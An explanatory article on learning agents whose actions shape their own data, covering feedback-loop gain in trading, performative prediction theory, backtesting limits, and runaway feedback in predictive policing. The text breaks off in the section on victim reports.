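# Online learning agents whose own actions change the data they learn from

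## What a reflexive environment is and how an agent learns in one

An online learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and keeps adjusting how it chooses them, using data that arrives while it is in use. Some of these programs, such as one that forecasts rain, have no effect on what they learn about. Others change it. A trading program's orders move the prices it learns from. When a developer trains a chat assistant on users' ratings, the assistant's answers shape what those users come to expect and how they rate the next answer.

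A reflexive environment is one whose future behaviour depends on the beliefs and actions of the agent or of agents like it. An agent in such an environment is part of a feedback loop, in which its actions change the data that determine its next actions. Some of these loops die out or settle, while others grow until the money runs out or somebody intervenes.

### Three ways to adapt

In most machine learning, a developer trains a model on data that has already been collected, releases the model and seldom or never updates it. Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018) call this batch learning in *Online Learning*. Online learning means updating a model or policy (a rule for choosing actions) from data that arrives while it is in use. In the textbook version, the learner works in rounds. For example, a spam filter receives an email, predicts whether it is spam, receives the right answer, computes a loss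 (a number measuring how wrong the prediction was) and adjusts its model before the next email.

The usual performance measure for such a learner is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

regret = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − min_w Σ ℓₜ(w)

Here wₜ is the model in round t, and ℓₜ is the loss function for that round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner does about as well, on average, as that best fixed model. But both sums run over the same sequence of data, and this causes trouble for a trading agent. Stock price prediction is one of Hoi and colleagues' own examples, and for a program that only predicts, the comparison is fair. Once the program trades on its predictions, a different model would have placed different orders and produced different prices. The "best fixed model" is then the best one on a price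 history that it would not itself have created, so low regret guarantees less than it seems to. (The theory of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts, deals with this problem directly.)

In practice an AI system can take in new experience in three ways, and people often blur them.

The most literal kind of online learning changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, while the model serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) illustrates this with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot. Whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, CodeBot's weights change, so after six months its users have a different model from the one that evaluators tested. At that time, the leading chat models did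 not yet learn this way at scale. The nearest everyday example, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, is the social media feed, which adjusts to each user's interests in real time.

Periodic retraining separates learning from use. The developer gathers data for a while, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, and the weights stay fixed until the next release. If the interval between releases is short enough, this distinction nearly disappears, and Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, uses the term "online training" for frequent retraining as well. To show why models need retraining, the course describes one that predicts flower purchases from July and August data and then fails around Valentine's Day. In that example, the time of year changed the data. In a reflexive environment, the model's own output also changes the data, so retraining may cause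 the next shift as well as adapt the model to the last one.

A system can also keep its weights fixed and adapt through what it reads. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model acts by using software tools, often do this by storing notes on past attempts, which the model rereads before it acts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, use the word harness for everything around the model that can change like this, including its instructions, memory, skill files and control code. They note that retraining a large model after every session would cost far too much, and that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that developers find it hard to audit or delete knowledge stored in the weights. It reports that, for these reasons, most deployed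 agents rely on external stores that people can inspect. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* likewise describes memory and revised instructions as already arriving, and routine weight updates as the harder step.

An agent can learn even when its weights are fixed. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small language model 109 tasks across four environments, including a code repository and a database. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average with no memory of earlier tasks, and 49.4% of the time with records of its earlier attempts in its context (the text it reads before it answers). Adding weight updates as well raised the success rate only to 51.6%.

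Gains from adapting through text can be lost, too. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent that rewrote its own instructions worked through 50 tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, then 50 in which needless questions counted against it. Its success rate on the tasks that called for questions rose by 15.5 percentage points while it was practising them, then fell by 13 points during the other 50. In neither experiment could the agent's actions alter later tasks, so these results show adaptation without a feedback loop.

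Any of the three kinds of adaptation can create a feedback loop. They differ in how fast the agent reacts and how easily somebody can undo the change. A misleading note in memory affects the next action, but a person can find and delete it. Retraining is slower, which gives the developer time to test. Updating the weights during use is fast and opaque, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likens removing one harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Google advises engineers to keep the ability to restore an earlier snapshot of the model. Restoring a snapshot helps, but it does not reverse the effects the model has already had on users or prices.

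### Prices and beliefs

The hedge fund manager George Soros did the most to make the idea of reflexivity in markets famous. In *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) argues that investors' beliefs move prices and that prices in turn change the facts the beliefs are about. A company with overpriced shares can issue new ones at that price and so raise its earnings per share, at least for a while. Easy credit pushes up property values, which makes borrowers look safer and credit easier still. In an earlier lecture, *General Theory of Reflexivity*, Soros (2009) gives a simple test, which is whether the truth of a statement depends on the effect of saying it. The truth of "this is a revolutionary moment" does, whereas whether it is raining does not depend on what anybody says. Soros calls a loop negative if it brings beliefs and facts closer together and positive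 if it drives them apart, and holds that a positive loop must end once the gap becomes too wide to ignore. He credits Keynes, the sociologist Robert Merton and the philosopher Karl Popper with earlier versions of the idea. By his own account, academic economists long ignored his version, though Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, judges it an important analytical contribution. Soros also limits the term to situations with "thinking participants", so applying it to software stretches his usage. But a program can be part of such a loop without thinking, as long as its orders depend on the price and the price depends on its orders.

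Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. A large purchase uses up the cheapest shares on offer, so the buyer has to pay more for the rest. The size of the impact depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell without moving the price far. Much of this liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference.

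Market makers face adverse selection, which means losing money because better-informed counterparties (the people or firms they trade with) accept mainly the offers that favour themselves. For example, a dealer who offers one price for every used car of a given model will mostly buy the bad ones. Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, magnifies gains and losses. When prices fall, lenders may force the borrower to sell, which pushes prices down further.

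### A loop in shares

Suppose every 1,000 shares bought permanently raise the price by 1 cent, and nobody else is trading. A trend-following agent buys 1,200 shares for every cent of the latest price rise. It first buys 1,000 shares, for whatever reason. The price rises by 1 cent, so the agent buys 1,200 more. That raises the price by 1.2 cents, so it buys 1,440, and so on. The table compares this agent with one that buys 800 shares for each cent.

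| Purchase | Agent buying 1,200 shares for each cent of rise | Agent buying 800 shares for each cent of rise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1st follow-up | 1,200 | 800 |
| 2nd follow-up | 1,440 | 640 |
| 3rd follow-up | 1,728 | 512 |
| 10th follow-up | 6,192 | 107 |
| Total price rise by then | 32.2 cents | 4.6 cents |

The outcome depends on the ratio of each purchase to the one before it, which engineers call the gain of the loop. The gain equals the number of shares the agent buys for each one-cent rise, divided by the number needed to move the price by one cent. It is 1.2 and 0.8 for the two agents. With a gain of g, the nth follow-up purchase is 1,000 × gⁿ shares, so the purchases grow without limit if g is above 1 and shrink towards zero if g is below 1. When they shrink, the total approaches 1,000 / (1 − g) shares. For the timid agent this is 5,000 shares, which raises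 the price by 5 cents instead of the 1 cent that the first purchase would have caused alone.

The gain also depends on the market. If liquidity falls so that 600 shares move the price by a cent, the timid agent's gain becomes 800 / 600, or about 1.33, and its loop runs away even though its rule has not changed.

A self-reinforcing loop can die out even in a linear system, where effects stay proportional to causes. The 800-share loop does, which contradicts the claim in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. The paper's broader advice, to focus more on whether a loop converges than on whether it is positive or negative, holds up better. The paper also notes that real systems are often nonlinear, and that this can stabilise a loop. For example, an agent may run out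 of cash, or other traders may start selling once the price looks too high.

The agent in the example creates a feedback loop by following a fixed rule, without learning. Fixed rules also did the automatic selling in the crash of May 2010. A learning agent could instead choose its multiplier by studying past prices. While it buys 800 shares for each 1-cent rise, it will find that each such rise leads to a further rise of 0.8 cents. This estimate is correct, but it measures only the effect of the agent's own buying. If the agent takes it as evidence of a trend worth following and buys more shares per cent, the measured trend gets stronger, and its buying can pass the threshold of 1,000 shares per cent, where the loop stops dying out.

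### Four channels

An agent's actions can affect the data it learns from through four channels, and real cases often combine them. Pagan and colleagues cover the first three in some form in their classification, which focuses on automated decisions such as lending and hiring.

In the simplest channel, the action changes the outcome. A lender who thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower does default, the default seems to confirm the original prediction. Similarly, the share-buying agent's purchases produce the price rise it then responds to.

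An agent's actions can also change its data by determining what it observes. Lenders find out whether a borrower repays only if they approve the loan, and employers learn how skilled applicants are only if they hire them. The data can change this way even if the world doesn't, and a mistaken rejection produces no data that could correct it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Feedback loops can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and clicks on its recommendations gradually corrected the estimate.

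Counterparties can also respond to the action. Loan applicants who know how a lender scores them may open several credit lines to improve their scores without becoming better able to repay. When inspectors have too few staff to cover every site, violations may rise at the sites they don't inspect. Adverse selection is another example. This channel differs from the others because the response is strategic. People look for the agent's errors and exploit them, so the data the agent gets back can be worst where its model is weakest.

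The classification follows a single decision-maker, so it omits the last channel, in which other agents may act the same way at the same time. In markets this can take the form of crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions or follow similar signals, or herding, in which traders act alike because they copy one another or respond in the same way to the same information. Suppose the share-buying example had five agents instead of one, each buying 240 shares for every cent the price last rose. Alone, each agent would have a gain of 0.24, and its purchases would fade from 1,000 shares to 240, then 58, then 14, so testing the agents separately would find nothing wrong. Together they buy 1,200 shares for each cent, and their purchases grow each round, even if none of them has any information about the others.

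## What theory says about learning from data the model has changed

When a model changes its own data, developers usually respond by retraining it on the newer data. Economists worried about the underlying problem, that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts, long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, illustrates their argument with a square graph that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. So some forecast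 comes true even after publication, as long as the outcome never jumps in response to a tiny change in the forecast.

This proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) asked when retraining finds such a model and how good that model is.

### When retraining settles

In ordinary machine learning the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives for each model θ the data that would appear if the developer deployed that model. The developer doesn't know the map, and sees data only from models already in use. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

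PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a data point, ℓ is the loss and E stands for the average. The model appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. A developer who retrains varies only the θ in the loss, and takes the data from the current model, θₜ, as given:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk.

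Whether the steps settle depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by 1, their data distributions differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. A high γ means that the data determine the best model precisely.

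Suppose two developers start with models a distance d apart. Their data then differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most βεd, and their retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ε is below γ/β, that factor is below 1 and each round brings the models closer. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The factor εβ/γ works like the gain in the share-buying loop, where follow-up purchases died out if the gain was below 1.

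According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the same threshold is enough for a learner that updates after every data point, provided that its steps keep shrinking. They add that releasing every update works well when the model has little influence on its data. When the model has more influence, the learner reaches the stable model faster if it collects more data between releases.

### Why the stable model isn't the best one

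One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is small enough to work by hand. To give it a story, suppose a bank has two kinds of borrower, X = +1 and X = −1, and Y is 1 if the borrower repays. The bank's model predicts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θX, so θ measures how much difference it makes between the two groups. A better prediction brings better loan terms, which make repayment easier, so the true probability also depends on θ:

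P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If the bank starts by treating everybody alike (θ = 0), 70% of the first group repay and 30% of the second. The model with the lowest squared error on these data has θ = 0.2. Once the bank uses it, each group's repayment rate moves from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 away from one half, so the next retraining gives θ = 0.25, and the one after that 0.2625. Repeated retraining converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4.

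| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.267 | 0.4 |
| Predicted repayment, X = +1 | 76.7% | 90% |
| Actual repayment, X = +1 | 76.7% | 80% |
| Average squared loss | 0.179 | 0.170 |

The stable model is exactly right about its borrowers. The optimal model is overconfident by ten percentage points but has a lower loss, because it drives the two groups further apart, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. The loss from chance falls from 0.179 to 0.160, while the overconfidence adds only 0.010. Retraining can't find this model, because if the bank deployed it and kept retraining, θ would fall to 0.3, then 0.275, and so on back down to 0.267.

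Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting a model to current conditions "learning" and changing the conditions to suit the model "steering". Retraining uses only learning, while the optimal model also uses steering. Steering helps whoever wants a low loss, but it may leave the people in the data worse off. In the bank example, the optimal model lowers the second group's repayment rate to 20%, from 30% under equal treatment.

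### When it doesn't settle

If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also give a case in which no value of ε applies. The model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if that number is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A road behaves somewhat like this if it fills up whenever an app forecasts that it will be clear. If the model predicts 0, the outcomes are 1, so the retrained model predicts 1, the outcomes become 0, and the predictions alternate forever. No model is stable, although the optimal one is 1/2. The cause is the jump in outcomes at 1/2. Such jumps arise whenever somebody acts on a cutoff, for example when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level.

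A small ε isn't enough by itself to make retraining converge, either. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best-fitting model is always at one end of the permitted range. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, retraining flips between 1 and −1 however weak the model's influence is.

In general, a cleverer procedure probably can't find a stable model in a reasonable time where plain retraining fails. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding a sufficiently accurate stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists don't expect there to be a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria. The problem stays hard even with squared loss and data that shift in proportion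 to the model. This result covers the worst case, and particular problems with εβ/γ above 1 may still be easy.

### What low regret buys

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided this obstacle by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The developer keeps every model the learner used over T rounds and, for each prediction, picks one at random with equal probability. Farina and Perdomo proved that this mixture approaches stability if the models come from any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result holds for every distribution map, including maps with jumps and maps far above the old threshold.

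The exact guarantee, averaged over the random data, is

mixture's loss on its own data ≤ lowest loss of any single fixed model on those same data + regret/T

A no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss, so it also holds against a population that reacts to each model. The only other term in the proof is the difference between the data the learner drew and the data it would draw on average, which averages out to zero.

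In the alternating example, if the developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch, the predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and converge to 1/2. In this case the mixture becomes optimal as well as stable.

In general it need not. A mixture is "stable" here if a developer who looks back over the data has no reason to replace the mixture with any one fixed model. As with regret for a trading agent, this comparison uses data that the fixed model would not have produced. The theorem also doesn't imply that the learner's latest model has stopped changing, since the guarantee covers a model picked at random from the whole history.

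Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That claim is fair if a runaway loop means endless retraining in which each model looks wrong as soon as its data arrive, but it's a stretch for the loops that worry people in markets. The proof assumes bounded losses, so it doesn't cover an agent whose purchases grow without limit. It also puts no limit on the damage an agent does along the way.

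The result also extends to several learners that share an environment. Earlier guarantees held only if the learners' combined influence was small, a condition that gets harder to meet as more learners join. Farina and Perdomo assume only that each learner has low regret on its own data. A market with many learners could therefore be stable in their sense but still bad for everyone in it.

### How bad a stable model can be

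Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which retraining converges to the worst model available. Their formula can be read as a firm choosing an effort θ between 0 and 1, which produces demand z = 0.75θ. The firm earns θz and pays θ²/2 for its effort, so at full effort its profit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. But if the firm treats the latest demand as fixed, its best effort appears to be z. Starting from full effort, it cuts its effort to 0.75, then to 0.56, then to 0.42, and its profit shrinks towards zero. Here ε is 0.75 and β and γ are both 1, so the convergence theorem applies and guarantees that the firm converges to zero effort, where its profit is lowest. In Miller and colleagues' problem, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β.

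Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to the data. This bound is useful when L is small. In the problem above, however, Miller and colleagues point out that it is at least as large as the distance from the stable model to the edge of the permitted range, so it is uninformative.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated (events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time) and stable, but explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. As a simple illustration, suppose an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could predict the resulting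 outcomes better. But announcing 100% would make the event certain and reduce the forecast error to zero.

People aim for stability mostly because they can reach it and check it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats stability as a stand-in for optimality and notes that the main methods for reaching it only require retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a developer can check for stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it beats the old one. There is no such check for optimality, because the current data generally don't show how any other model would perform once deployed. Miller and colleagues instead estimate how the data respond to different models, then choose the model that does best under the estimated response. This requires deploying different models and observing how the data change.

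### What retraining misses and what it favours

A model can affect how widely outcomes spread as well as their average. A trading agent, for instance, may make prices more volatile. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that retraining is suboptimal in this case, even in a simple setting with one parameter and squared loss. If raising the parameter by 1 shifts the average outcome by m and the standard deviation by s, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction s²/(1 − m)². With m = 0.4 and s = 0.3, that is 25%. The retrained model matches the average perfectly, but the developer has treated the spread as fixed, although the model partly causes it.

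Kabra and Patel also studied retraining on a fixed number of data points per round. Random error in one batch changes the model, which changes the next batch, so the model never quite settles. If the spread is fixed and m is 0.9, the mean squared error levels off at more than five times what a single batch would cause without feedback. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters or on large changes to them, can fix both problems. But to set the right penalty for the spread problem, the developer needs to know the quantities that describe the feedback.

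Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Suppose the average time people spend watching a video is a × quality + b × the platform's own prediction, because the platform gives prominence to videos that it expects people to watch. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, retraining gives

new prediction = (a × quality + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges only if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, and the limit is quality multiplied by a/(1 + δ − b). A large enough penalty therefore ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. In Hardt's illustration, a click is 90% the result of display ranking and 10% the result of item quality, and repeated optimisation still settles on quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds. Hardt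 stresses that the process preserves the ranking of the items but not the absolute numbers.

Even the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for every item. In Hardt's formula for the uneven case, without a penalty, the prediction for each item settles at its signal divided by 1 − b. An item with a signal of 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 4, while one with a signal of 1 and b = 0.8 settles at 5, so the weaker item ranks higher. The theory also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, which isn't true for a lender that has stopped approving a whole group of applicants.

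In Hardt's framework, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the bank example, θ rose by 0.2 and then by 0.05, and the ratio of these changes, 0.25, is ε. With ε and μ known, the bank could calculate either the stable model or the optimal one without more retraining. The method works because the bank changed its model and saw the data respond. It fails if the economy was also changing for other reasons, because the ratio then mixes the two effects. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to such mixed cases, with versions of stability and optimality that change over time.

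### What past data can't show about a trading model

Traders commonly test a model on historical prices before risking money on it. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, calls a forecaster's expected loss its historical risk when nobody acts on its forecasts and its deployment risk when somebody does. Deployment risk is performative risk for a time series, and it also depends on how much capital follows the forecasts.

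Schmitt's first theorem uses about the simplest market imaginable:

next price change = m(H) + k × A + noise

H is the price history, m(H) is the part of the next price change that the history predicts, A is the agent's trade and k is the effect of each unit traded on that change. The agent wasn't trading in the historical data, so A is always zero and the data look the same whether k is 0, 1 or −5. A longer history of the same kind wouldn't help to estimate k, but deployment risk depends on it. If a forecaster gets m(H) exactly right and trades an amount equal to its forecast, deployment adds k² times the average squared forecast to its loss. This added loss is zero if k is 0, and 25 times as large when k is −5 as when k is 1.

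One might hope that historical tests at least put models in the right order. Schmitt's second theorem shows that they may not. Let H now be a trading signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the price change equal H plus noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. A confident forecaster predicts H and a cautious one predicts only a quarter of it. When traders act on a forecast of cH, their orders use up some of the opportunity, and the price change becomes H − γαcH plus noise. Here α is the level of adoption and γ is the strength of crowding (it has nothing to do with the γ in the convergence theorem). The expected squared loss is

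(c(1 + γα) − 1)² + σ²

With γ = 1.35, the two forecasters compare as follows.

| Adoption (α) | Confident forecaster (c = 1) | Cautious forecaster (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (historical test) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The confident forecaster easily beats the cautious one on the historical data, but does worse once adoption passes about 0.44. At full adoption, its followers trade so heavily that the price change becomes −0.35H plus noise, and it no longer gets the direction right. Always forecasting zero would do better, with a loss of 1.25. The cautious forecaster does better than it did on the historical data, because crowding shrinks the price change towards its low forecast.

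Schmitt chose these numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from a market. Each column also assumes that everyone who adopts a forecaster adopts the same one. Still, real markets show effects in the same direction. Schmitt cites published strategies that lose their predictive power as others copy them, and August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed together.

### Randomised trades, and when past data are enough

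The historical data lack variation in the agent's trades, but the agent's operator can supply it. Suppose a fund tosses a coin before each order and, depending on the result, trades slightly more or slightly less than its model recommends. The coin toss is unrelated to the news or the model's forecast, so any systematic difference between the price changes after heads and after tails comes from the extra trading. Schmitt proves that with randomised actions like these, an ordinary regression recovers k, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many trades. Staggered launches and other outside variation in the agent's actions can serve the same purpose.

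Recording what a deployed model does may not be enough to measure its effect. If the agent always buys when the signal is strong, nobody can tell from the records how much of the price rise that follows came from the signal and how much from the buying. More generally, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the guarantees for recovering the effect of predictions no longer hold when the predictions are a smooth, fixed function of the inputs. They advise developers to record predictions along with outcomes, and list randomised predictions among the conditions that make the effect measurable.

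Schmitt's proof covers only short-term effects proportional to the size of the trade. In real markets, price impact grows roughly with the square root of order size, so an order 100 times larger moves the price about 10 times as far. A straight line drawn from small experimental trades would therefore overstate the impact of large ones. A fund also can't use the method to learn what would happen if its competitors adopted the same model, because it can randomise only its own orders.

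Should everyone distrust historical tests, then? No, and Schmitt gives a bound that shows who can rely on them:

|deployment risk − historical risk| ≤ L × average of (κ × size of the agent's action)

L is the most that the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit, and κ is the most that one unit of action can shift the outcome. Suppose, as in the share-buying example, that 1,000 shares move the price by 1 cent, and that loss is the absolute forecast error in cents, so L is 1. An agent that trades 100 shares at a time can have a gap of at most 0.1 cents, which may be too small to matter. If it trades 100,000 shares at a time, the bound is $1, and its historical score could be useless.

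This matches the distinction economists make between price takers, who are too small to affect the market, and price makers. The size of the gap doesn't depend on the model's complexity. A one-line rule that controls billions may have a far larger gap than a huge neural network that manages a little money.

The bound requires a value for κ, which Schmitt's first theorem shows can't be estimated from a history without the agent's trades. The value has to come from experiments or from evidence about the impact of similar orders. The size of the action also has to include the actions of everyone who uses the same forecasts, because agents that are harmless alone can move the price together, as the five share-buying agents did. Schmitt therefore recommends that developers recalculate a model's performance at rising levels of adoption and simulate many similar agents together as well as testing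 each one alone.

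## Predictive policing: a learner that sees only where it looks

Predictive policing software is the standard example of an agent whose actions determine what it observes. It forecasts where crime will happen so a police force can send patrols there, and it learns from the force's crime records. Officers on patrol record the crimes they come across, so a district with more patrols produces more records even if it has no more crime than other districts. The software then forecasts more crime there, and the force sends more patrols.

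The best-known product was PredPol. According to The Markup (2021), an investigative news outlet, professors at UCLA developed it from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet across, and officers get a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts for their shift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast crime rate of an area at time t as

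λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of its past recorded crimes. Each new record raises the forecast by θω, and ω determines how fast that increase fades. The formula treats a crime that an officer found the same as one that a resident reported.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because it can be estimated from health surveys, independently of the police. To estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square, they combined a 2011 national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a made-up list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white,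 low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each square in 2011. Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

That result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm used a fixed set of records. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime in every square the algorithm targeted, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The forecasts for targeted squares then increasingly exceeded those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% increase was assumed, the simulation doesn't show whether patrols actually find more crime.

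Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, as the estimate assumes. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the loop doesn't depend on the estimate. Even if the records were representative at the start, the extra discoveries would make them unrepresentative.

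### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each crime recorded in district B. The police force has one patrol to send each day.

1. Draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. Each district's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of the recorded crime.
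2. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. Suppose this happens on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B.

Ensign and colleagues want each district to get the same share of patrols as it has of crime, which here means 52.4% for B. Suppose the urn starts half black. The next ball to go in is black with probability

(0.5 × 0.11) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 52.4%

so B's share tends to rise, as it should. But it doesn't stop at 52.4%. By then the next added ball is black with probability 54.8%, and when B's share reaches 60%, with probability 62.3%. B's small advantage counts twice, because a visit there is more likely to find a crime and because B also gets more visits. The pull disappears only when B has everything, and Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn ends up there with probability 1. If the two rates are exactly equal, luck decides. Starting from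 one ball of each colour, the urn settles at a random split, and every split is equally likely.

If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and keeps every ball, its average course takes about 22 million visits to reach 75% black, because each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills up. That is too slow to matter to any police force. But PredPol gives old crimes less weight and eventually drops them, which keeps the urn small. In an extreme case, a force makes 1,000 patrols a month and divides them according to the previous month's discoveries alone. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a factor of 1.1 every month. The table gives average results.

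| Month | Patrols to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | Patrols to B with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 500 |
| 2 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 524 |
| 3 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 524 |
| 13 | 758 | 24 | 83 | 524 |
| 25 | 908 | 9 | 100 | 524 |
| 49 | 990 | 1 | 109 | 524 |

After two years, the force has recorded nearly eleven times as much crime in B as in A, although the true ratio is still 1.1. The software's forecasts also look excellent, because almost all the crime that officers find is where it predicted. The model fits the data it produces, like the worst stable models in the theory of retraining.

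The correction in the last column divides each district's discoveries by the number of patrols it received, which gives back the true rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by throwing records away. When a patrol finds a crime, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If a share p of patrols goes to A, the expected numbers of surviving records per patrol are

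A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so the kept records come in the ratio of the true rates, λ_A to λ_B. Suppose both rates are 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves 9 from each. A police force could apply this filter without access to the software's code, since it changes only the data going in. The filtered data are noisier, however, because the force has discarded 82 of its 100 records.

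Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Oakland's figures for 1,000 simulated days, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379. The area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to estimated drug use. It ended up with all of them when the urn ran without the filter, but its share settled near 56.7% with the filter.

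### Victim reports and field trials

PredPol's main defence was that its software doesn't use arrests or drug offences. Burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so a system that learns from their reports shouldn't depend on where officers go. The company's CEO told The Markup that some areas got more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime.

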